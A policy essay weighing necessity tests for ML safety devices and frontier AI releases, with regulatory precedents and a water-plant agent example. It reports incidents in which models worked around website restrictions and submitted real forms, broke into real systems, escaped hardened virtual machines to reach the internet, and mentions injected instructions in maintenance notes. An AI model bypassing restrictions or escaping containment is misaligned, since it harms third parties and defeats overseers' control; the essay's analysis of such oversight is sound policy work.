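The difference comes from the criteria for the compulsory list. A category is listed if it poses a serious inherent risk and meets at least one other condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards, repeated serious accidents, or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. None of these conditions concerns whether simpler machinery could do the same job. A notified body can reject the press camera for failing to detect hands in poor light, but not because a light curtain would have been enough.

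### Does a frozen model evolve?

Most ML safety products learn only during development. Engineers then freeze the parameters, so every copy behaves the same way. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the compulsory assessment covers these products.

Under the regulation's preamble, the assessment should not apply to software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out certain programmed functions. A person detector with a frozen model fits the first description but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its rules. Gorenflos López treats the two descriptions as extremes with many gradations between them, and suggests that official guidance might settle the matter.

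The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a broad working definition that covers any ML operating on generalisations from data, whether it was trained before or during use. The institute points out that the regulation singles out these systems for their data dependence, opacity and autonomy, and that a frozen network can have all three. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also concludes that frozen networks are included, arguing that they can respond to new patterns. That argument is weak by itself, because a light curtain also responds to hands it has not detected before.

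Both organisations sell assessments, so they benefit from a broad definition. But the institute's view has some practical weight because its certification body is also a notified body.

A better argument for the broad view is that the two ML categories would be almost empty if frozen models didn't count. TR 5469 allows only offline learning wherever AI can affect safety, so hardly any manufacturer should be building a safety function that keeps learning in use. On the other hand, "self-evolving" is a strange description of a device that never changes, and the EU could have written "trained" instead. A cautious manufacturer would assume that a frozen model counts.

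For the press camera, the dispute may not matter much yet. Even on the narrow view, the camera would count as a device that detects people, and its maker could avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the regulation, although manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime. The dispute would matter more for a machine on neither list, such as an ordinary conveyor that uses a frozen network to stop when someone climbs on.

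Official guidance on how the EU Machinery Regulation applies to AI is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission released four chapters of its guide in November 2026, none of them on AI, and the drafting group had not fully agreed on the AI text. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a court may have to settle how the regulation applies to AI.

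IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations requested a delay of at least 24 months for the ML categories because nobody had settled what the wording meant. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that a delay would put more unsafe machines into use. By March 2026, the industry associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

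### A heavier procedure is not a necessity test

Compulsory assessment discourages manufacturers from using ML by making it more expensive than a conventional device. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, warns that the high-risk list may raise assessment costs. The cost does not depend on whether the ML is needed.

Suppose an outside assessment costs €100,000 (an invented figure). One company sells 10,000 machine-learning cameras for small presses where a light curtain would be enough, so the assessment adds €10 to the cost of each camera. Another company builds ten machines for bending large sheets, where no conventional guard works, and the assessment adds €10,000 to the cost of each machine. The second company is more likely to drop its product, although its customers are the ones who need machine learning. A necessity test would stop the first company and let the second proceed to the safety assessment.

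Manufacturers can also avoid the heavier procedure by changing what they claim for the product. An article in DGUV Forum describes AI assistance systems as a way to gain some benefit from AI without a rigorous proof of safety. If the camera only warns the worker, and a light curtain still stops the ram, the camera doesn't have to perform the safety function. However, workers may come to trust the warning and take less care.

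German accident insurers state the clearest preference for conventional designs. The first principle in DGUV's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is that conventional technology should be preferred over AI if it can carry out the task. The second is that an AI assistance system cannot count as a safety function. DGUV says the first principle reflects the state of technology at the time and should be adapted or even abandoned as technology advances.

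This is nearly a necessity test, but DGUV doesn't say who must show that conventional technology would fail, or what happens if they don't. Germany could not easily make the principle a condition of sale, because the Machinery Regulation forbids member states to block compliant machines for reasons that the regulation already covers. But member states can set rules to protect workers who install or use machines, so a country might be able to apply a necessity test to the factory that buys the camera, though not to the company that makes it.

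### Necessity in data protection

EU data protection law requires an impact assessment when using personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation that decides how to use the data must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting the processing, and the regulator can forbid it.

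This assessment covers the need for the data, not the need for ML. Suppose the press camera stores video of workers for a month. The factory would have to explain why it needs the recordings, and might decide to delete each image within a second. Replacing the neural network with a fixed motion-detection rule that used the same images would not change the factory's answer. The tank monitor reads only pressure and temperature, so it would need no assessment, however opaque its model.

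The two questions sometimes overlap. If a light curtain, which collects no personal data, protected the worker just as well as the camera, a regulator could find the camera's images unnecessary, and the factory would have to give up the ML that uses them.

### American and British government rules

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organisations to take into account "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they decide how to manage AI risks. An organisation could follow this advice with a serious comparison or a one-line note. As with the American-led guidance on industrial control systems, the framework is voluntary and the organisation judges its own work.

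White House Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that controls safety-critical functions in dams or electricity grids. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, costs, data quality and effects on people's rights. Someone who didn't build the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system and train its operators.

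Agencies had a year to meet the requirements, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. An agency that wants an ML system for a dam's floodgates has to show an expected benefit, but it could do that by comparing the system with the current manual procedure, without considering a float switch.

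Britain's Ministry of Defence treats the decision to use AI as an ethical choice in itself. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, states that it may be unethical to use a system whose harms to people outweigh its benefits, and that there may be a strong ethical case for using AI that would clearly do good. This net-benefit test can count for or against AI. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for applying the policy.

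Together, the policy and the ministry's separate safety case for each option would let a reviewer see why a team had dropped a fixed-rule controller, but they would not require the team to use the controller if it was adequate.

### Projects that an assessment stopped

The clearest examples come from data protection. In 2019, a French regional government planned to use face recognition at the entrances of two high schools, in Nice and Marseille. It sent its impact assessment to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, which concluded that badges could control entry with far less intrusion. A court in Marseille annulled the region's decision in 2020.

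Sweden's regulator reached a similar result in 2019, after a school in Skellefteå had used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. It fined the school board 200,000 kronor, finding that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively and that the board's impact assessment was inadequate. In both cases the conventional alternative was preferred because it used less sensitive data, so a face recognition system with hand-written rules would also have been rejected.

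A project can resume after a failed assessment. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its impact assessment was deficient. The force stopped using it, revised its policies and later resumed.

There is little comparable evidence that a general AI rule has stopped a safety equipment project. The EU's high-risk duties and compulsory ML assessments have not started, and companies rarely publish the designs they abandon. In the French case, the regulator saw the plan before the gates opened, it could name a specific alternative, and a court could enforce the result. This suggests that a general AI rule would need the same conditions to work for safety equipment.

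## What frontier developers must show before they deploy

None of the main laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, requires a developer to show that a release is necessary or that its benefits outweigh its risks. European Union law requires the developer to judge whether the risk is acceptable. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report on them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a net-benefit test in its policy, but the policy is voluntary and Anthropic applies the test itself.

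### Risk acceptance in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as attacks on critical infrastructure. These duties are separate from those for high-risk systems. Developers can meet the systemic-risk duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also show compliance in another way.

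According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to setting criteria for acceptable risk, judging its model against them, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. Suppose a company's limit is that its model must not enable someone with a basic science degree to make a dangerous virus. If tests suggest that the model could, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If the model stays within the limit, the company can release it even if last year's model already met its customers' needs.

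The commitment mentions neither benefits nor alternatives, so it is an acceptability test. The company writes its own criteria, much as a medical device manufacturer does under ISO 14971, but no notified body checks the result before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, but the release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes.

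The Code does use one comparison between models. Signatories normally need independent evaluators to test their model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes exemptions for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for one that can show its model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. The second exemption resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices. In both, the comparison reduces the evidence a company must supply but doesn't identify the safest option.

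### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53* lists four duties for developers:

- publish a safety framework
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

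An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that doesn't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

A developer has a duty to disclose but no burden of proof to meet before release, so it could report a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply. It would break the law if it ignored its own published framework, but the attorney general would have to bring the case.

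Legislators in both states first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Even the original bans were acceptability tests, which a developer could have passed without considering a safer alternative.

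South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. It too regulates how developers manage the risks but does not require them to show that they need the model.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

Because the laws leave so much to developers, their own frameworks often determine what they must show. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

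The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regular risk reports, with stronger safeguards at capability thresholds | "High" capability before release, "Critical" capability during development | A "critical capability level" |
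| Showing | The benefits to the world justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks | A safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who judges | Anthropic, which also aims for outside review | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group and overseen by a board committee | A governance body within the company |
| Competitors' conduct | Affects which commitments apply | Can lead to changed safeguards | Affects how much some safeguards are worth |

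None of the three companies commits to showing that a release is necessary. OpenAI's release rule concerns only risk. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it said that plans for reducing risk should account for the overall balance of benefits and risks, but its safety cases address the risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set an acceptability test, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its risk reports now explain whether the company believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports come out every three to six months.

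A net-benefit test is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 15,000 lives a year through medical research but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that killed 100 million people (invented figures). That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the model would pass. If the chance were 2 in 10,000, expected deaths would be 20,000 and the model would fail. By the 3/p rule, it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to show that the chance was no higher than 1 in 10,000. The result therefore depends on a probability that the company has to estimate by argument, and the company has an interest in the result.

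Outside review could help, and Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's reports still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI nevertheless considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

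In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, its strictest category, for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards during development as well as at release, but it did not have to show that a less capable model would not have met its customers' needs.

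Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make a rigorous argument difficult. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot the company has begun, in which four outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These checks are useful, but a favourable result would show that the controls work without showing that the company needed to train or release the model.

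*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A company could score well in all four areas without comparing its model with a safer alternative.

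### Marginal risk and safer alternatives

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose criminals who use existing models carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year. If releasing a new model to everyone would raise that number to 105, the marginal risk of the release is five attacks a year. Offering the model only to vetted security firms might raise it to 101, which would be a marginal risk of one attack a year.

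A company that looked only at marginal risk might decide that five more attacks were few compared with the 100 expected without the model, and release it to everyone. If it also compared release options, it would see that restricting access could prevent four of the five. A necessity test would require the restricted release if that achieved the company's purpose. Restricted access might be enough if the purpose was to help defenders find flaws, but not if it was to sell the model to millions of people.

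Measuring marginal risk can still be useful. If the new model drew customers away from a competitor with weaker safeguards, attacks might fall to 95 a year. A developer that counted only attacks involving its own model would miss this benefit.

The problem is that the baseline rises with each release. If each new model adds 5% to the number of attacks, the total more than doubles after 15 releases, even though every developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Medical devices have the same problem when each one needs only to be nearly as good as the last.

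A fixed baseline prevents this. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's policy suggests judging this against a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. SB 53 also limits the comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't use that exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous answer.

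Competitors' conduct has more influence on the companies' commitments. Anthropic changed its policy because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Some of its other commitments depend on other developers doing the same.

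OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would still keep those requirements more protective.

The argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove its competitors' models from the market. But it depends on a prediction about what would happen if the company held back, and every developer can make the same prediction about the others. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And even if a competitor's recklessness justifies releasing a model, it doesn't explain why the company can't release it more safely.

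### The internet access that two companies withdrew

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each cut off live internet access for some models in testing or training. With live access, a model can fill in forms on real websites and send requests to other people's computers. A stored copy of the web lets it read pages without contacting outside computers.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, according to the Anthropic report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A necessity test would not have helped,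 because Anthropic had already decided that the models should be offline and needed to check that they were.

Anthropic has since added such a check. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The October incidents bear more directly on necessity. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the actions included submitting real forms. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all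 its internal evaluations.

A test of whether a model fills in forms properly could use a copy of the website, so the real owner would receive nothing. Anthropic's decision to suspend live access for every evaluation suggests that it could do without it, at least for a while. The decision doesn't show that every test works as well offline as online, since a copied website may not behave like the original.

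After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. That review assessed whether the risk was acceptable, but the account doesn't describe any decision before the incident about which runs needed the internet.

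OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It then moved frontier training offline. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models now use a stored version of the web. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. All three reasons concern whether live access was safe enough, not whether training required it.

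Even so, OpenAI ended up with the kind of option a necessity test is meant to find. It is less clear whether the stored web would have been adequate earlier. Pages in a stored copy go out of date, and a model learning to book a train ticket needs a website that responds. OpenAI also says its stronger security requirements have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It might have been able to justify live access for some tasks, but less easily for tasks that only involved reading.

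A written comparison before training could have separated those tasks. There is no public sign that either company made one. With one, they might have limited live access to a few closely watched runs before the incidents instead of withdrawing it afterwards.

Moving offline did not remove the risk either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. The company therefore still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes an additional safeguard, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

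### The burden of proof from training to a customer's plant

A developer may have to show something different at each stage of a model's life, and evidence from one stage may be of little use in the next.

| Stage | Who makes the showing | What they must show | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Acceptable risk under the EU Code or its own framework, or net benefit in Anthropic's case | Mainly the developer |
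| Internal use | Developer | Much the same, plus summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for California | Mainly the developer |
| Public release | Developer | Acceptable risk under the EU Code, and a published report in California | The developer first, and regulators if they intervene |
| Use in a safety function | The manufacturer or operator of the equipment | Whatever the rules for that equipment require | An assessor, regulator or court |

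During training, outsiders have little opportunity to object. The EU Code covers decisions to continue development, but California requires developers to post a report only before they make a model available to others. A necessity test at this stage would be most useful for particular permissions, such as internet access, because the developer can name the task and try to do it another way. Listing alternatives to a whole general-purpose model is much harder, because the model may have thousands of uses nobody has thought of yet.

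Internal use of a model can be as risky as public release, because the model may have more access and fewer restrictions when a company's staff use it than when customers do. The rules don't fully reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, applies its risk process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, which concern the risk that a model gets around human oversight. An employee who wants to use Astra to reorganise a database wouldn't have to show that an ordinary script would fail.

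A developer has to present evidence about a model's risks when releasing it to the public, but in practice regulators have to find a reason to stop the release. If the evidence is inconclusive, a developer that follows the EU Code strictly should hold the model back, because the Code requires it to determine that the risk is acceptable. A less careful developer could interpret the same evidence generously and release the model, leaving the European Commission to act after people had started using it. In California, the developer could publish the inconclusive evidence and release the model.

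When a customer puts the model into a safety function, the burden moves to the customer or its supplier. Suppose a chemical company wants a frontier model to read the sensors on its heated tank and cut the heating when the pressure becomes dangerous. The developer's report might show that the model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but it wouldn't give the company a PFD for the tank. The company or its supplier would have to produce that evidence under IEC 61508, and a British employer would also have to justify under ALARP why it didn't use a pressure switch instead.

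A hosted model makes this harder because the developer may replace it while the customer is still using it. If the developer changed the model every three months, the chemical company would need to repeat the 299 failure-free trials that support a PFD of 0.01 each time, or nearly 1,200 trials a year, and finish each set before relying on the new version. A pressure switch would not need these repeat trials. The company could avoid some of them by paying for a fixed version of the model, if the developer offered one.

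## Whether frontier deployments should face a necessity test

A necessity test could work for particular uses of a frontier model, such as operating valves, but probably not for releasing a whole model. Governments have long required permission to use other hazardous things, such as radiation and toxic chemicals, and it has been easiest to judge need when the permission covered one narrow use.

### Radiation: showing a benefit before starting

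In Britain, nobody may start a new kind of activity involving radiation until the government has decided that its benefits outweigh the harm it may do to health. The UK government's guide to the rules, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), explains how ministers make this decision. The minister who decides must have no part in promoting the activity. One decision can cover a whole class of activity if the uses within it have broadly similar benefits and harms. Reactors of very different designs may therefore need separate decisions.

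This is a net-benefit test, and it can miss an obvious alternative. The UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) includes a recent application from the Home Office to X-ray the cabs of lorries arriving at ports with the driver still inside. A net-benefit test weighs what the scans would find against the driver's radiation dose. Under a necessity test, the Home Office would also have to explain why the driver can't get out first. It might have a good reason, such as avoiding long queues at a busy port.

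Approval can be slow. According to the UK government's *Justification Register*, the nuclear industry applied for a decision on new reactors on 4 June 2008 and got it on 18 October 2010, more than 28 months later. A developer that released a model every six months would have had four more models ready by then. The government approved the reactors, as it had approved THORP, a plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel, in 1993. Refusals of big projects seem to be rare, perhaps because few companies apply for something they expect ministers to reject.

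Activities that already existed in Britain before 6 February 2018 don't need a new decision, although the government can review them. A similar exemption for AI would leave every current model on the market and apply the test only to new models, including safer ones.

### Chemicals: showing that no alternative exists

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, contains a necessity test. Once the EU has put a substance on its authorisation list, a company may not use it after a set date without permission from the European Commission. The company can get permission by showing that it controls the risk adequately. Where no safe level can be set, as with many cancer-causing substances, the company must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Outsiders, including firms that sell a substitute, can submit evidence against the company's case.

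In 2016 the European Commission authorised a company to sell lead chromate pigments for yellow and red paint, but only for cases where their performance was really necessary. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The court held that an applicant hasn't met its burden of proof if uncertainty remains about whether alternatives exist. It also took the Commission's condition as a sign that the Commission hadn't settled that question. An AI licence limited to "cases where the model is necessary" would have the same flaw, because it would leave customers to judge necessity when the regulator was supposed to do so.

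In practice, the European Commission seldom refuses authorisation. Companies that apply in time may also keep using a substance while they wait for a decision, so delay helps them. In 2015 a group of suppliers applied to keep selling chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical, for metal plating and other uses. The Commission granted an authorisation in December 2020, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of it in 2023.

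That application was so broad that the alternatives were hard to judge. It covered many companies that plate many different parts, and a wider use makes it more likely that at least one company can't switch. For example, a substitute that works on one part may not suit an aircraft's landing gear.

### Ozone: essential uses only

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, led to a stricter rule. Governments phased out production but could make exceptions for essential uses. Under the definition they agreed in 1992, a use is essential only if it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. A company asks its government to nominate the use, an expert panel reviews the nomination, and the treaty's member governments decide together.

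The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed no new production of halons, which are used to put out fires, for 1994 because most uses had alternatives and existing stocks could cover the rest. They did allow CFCs for asthma inhalers, and renewed that exemption into the 2010s while manufacturers developed replacements. Patients bore some of the cost of the change, since Americans lost their cheap generic inhalers when the United States switched at the end of 2008.

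The treaty has a looser exemption for methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in soil. A government can get the exemption for a "critical" use, where going without the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative exists. Rich countries were supposed to have phased out methyl bromide by 2005, but for that year the treaty's members allowed the United States more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

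Some producers broke the rules. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and scientists traced much of a later rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China. They detected those emissions by sampling the air, a method that won't detect an unlicensed AI model.

### Why the developer should have to prove it

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't see what happens inside AI labs, and the company plans to bring in outside evaluators. Giving evaluators access doesn't fully solve the problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public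 can't check METR's conclusions. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would depend on evidence that the developer controls. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would give it a reason to show that evidence, at least in confidence.

The people at risk often have no say. The owners of the websites where Claude submitted forms in 2026 had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests. Suppose a release earns a developer $50 million but exposes other people to $80 million of expected harm. The developer gains even if society as a whole loses.

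An honest net-benefit test might catch that, but benefits are easy to assert. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and national security, and concludes that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These benefits may be real, but nobody can add them up and subtract the risk of a catastrophe. Need is easier to check, at least for a defined task. If an insurer wants the newest model to sort its claims, a tester can give the same 1,000 claims to an older model and count the errors.

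### Objections to a frontier test

Most uses of a frontier model aren't defined tasks of that kind. The press camera had one job, but a general-purpose model may write software, translate letters and plan experiments. Approval by class, as in radiation protection, wouldn't help much because the benefits and harms of these uses differ. Nearly every new model would pass if one use without a substitute were enough, and almost none would pass if every use had to. The best response is to apply the test to each proposed use rather than to the model.

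Many benefits also appear only after release, when millions of people try things the developer never thought of. REACH partly addresses this problem by exempting small quantities used for scientific research. A developer could likewise offer a new model to a limited group and apply for wider use once the group had found something that only this model could do. A thousand testers won't find everything that ten million would. But people can make most of their discoveries with a model that answers questions and writes code, so a test that applied only to control over dangerous equipment would probably prevent few of them.

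A regulator who rules that an older model is good enough is deciding what customers may buy, and may do it badly. Having the buyer state the requirement, and the reviewer check only whether a simpler option meets it, could limit this problem but wouldn't remove it. In the lead pigment case, somebody still had to decide how well the paint needed to perform. Buyers, like suppliers, can also pad their requirements to rule out simpler options.

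Delay also does harm, as it does with driverless cars, and 28 months would be too long for software that its developer replaces twice a year. Deadlines would help, as would standing approvals for uses that have already passed elsewhere. The EU lets chemical companies carry on while they wait, but an AI agent could do serious damage in its first week, so it would be better to run it with fewer permissions until the reviewer decides.

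The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not be bound by the test. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If one country required its developers to prove that each training run was necessary, some of the work might move abroad. The ozone treaty dealt with this problem by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined, and eventually every country joined. Nothing similar exists for AI training. The objection is much weaker for deployment, because a water company in Texas would need permission whether its agent came from San Francisco or Beijing, and a foreign developer would gain no advantage.

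### Testing the model, the deployment or the permission

A test of the whole model needs a rule for which models it covers, and most current rules are based on the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that computing power is an increasingly unreliable guide to what a model can do, although it still has advantages. It suggests, among other things, focusing on governing applications or organisations instead.

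Testing a particular deployment has a precedent in radiation law. The UK government's *Applications and approvals made under regulation 21E of JoPIIRR* records a 2018 application to keep using X-ray body scanners in prisons. For a specific place and purpose, a reviewer can name the alternatives, such as a search by hand or a sniffer dog. But a deployment can change after approval. A company might get approval for an agent that answers customers' emails and later connect it to the payment system.

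Applying the test to each permission would catch that change, because the new connection would need its own justification. A permission here means anything an agent may read, send, change or operate. Permissions are narrow, like the halon uses, and usually have an obvious conventional alternative, such as a short script or a switch, which somebody can often try in a day.

The drawback of applying the test to permissions is how many there are to examine. An agent with ten permissions also has 45 pairs of permissions, and two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. No regulator could examine them all, so the company using the agent would have to do most of the assessments. An independent assessor would examine a short list of serious permissions, such as operating physical equipment or changing the agent's own access.

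### An AI agent at a water plant

Suppose a supplier offers a town's water plant an agent built on a frontier model. The agent could read the plant's logs, advise its operators, or open and close its valves.

Staff at the plant want to use the logs to spot failing pumps earlier. For the sensor readings, a vibration alarm would probably do. The maintenance notes are harder, because one shift writes "pump 3 noisy" and another writes "no. 3 rattling again". Staff test three methods on 200 old notes, 40 of which describe an early sign of a real fault. A keyword search finds 22 of the 40, a small language model on the plant's own computer finds 35, and the frontier agent finds 37. If the plant needs to find at least 34, the job requires ML, but the small model is enough. The small model also keeps details of the plant's weak points off other people's servers.

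The supplier also suggests that the agent could advise operators on dosing. When rain makes the river cloudy, operators add more coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that the filters can catch it. They already have a table of doses, and they can also do a jar test, stirring different doses into samples of water to see which clears best. For a year, the plant records the agent's advice without showing it to anyone. The agent's dose is close to the table's on 340 days. On the other 25, jar tests show that the agent's dose works better 15 times and the table's 10 times.

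If the agent and the table were equally good, the agent would still do better on 15 or more of those 25 days about one time in five, so the trial doesn't show that the agent is better. Operators who do a jar test on every cloudy day may need neither the agent nor the table. The case for the agent would be stronger if the river could change before operators could finish the test.

Permission to move valves is the most dangerous and the hardest to justify. The agent would adjust the chlorine at night, when nobody is on site. An ordinary controller can measure the chlorine and open or close the valve to correct it, with a separate switch that stops dosing at a fixed limit. These fixed rules don't have to cope with unusual events, such as a faulty sensor and a failed pump on the same night, because the plant can shut down and call an operator.

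If the operator lives an hour away and the town's tank holds 12 hours of water, the plant doesn't need the agent. If the tank held only 30 minutes' worth, a shutdown could leave the town without water for drinking or firefighting. The agent might then be necessary, but only if a second sensor, a bigger tank or a night shift wouldn't solve the problem. It would still have to pass an acceptability test before it controlled any valves.

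The risk of each permission also depends on the others. Contractors write some of the maintenance notes, and a contractor could hide an instruction in one. An agent that can only read notes might produce a misleading report, but one that can also move valves might carry out the instruction. The plant should therefore reassess what the agent can read before letting it operate any equipment.

### What current proposals would make developers show

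None of the main proposals for frontier models would require a developer to show that simpler or less capable AI is inadequate. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested agreeing on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people.

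| Proposal | What the developer must show | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Acceptability test |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: superintelligence | No showing would be enough | Ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: other advanced AI | After a pause, that it meets a new department's rules | Probably an acceptability test |
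| Academic licensing proposals | That the system meets set standards before deployment | Mostly acceptability tests |

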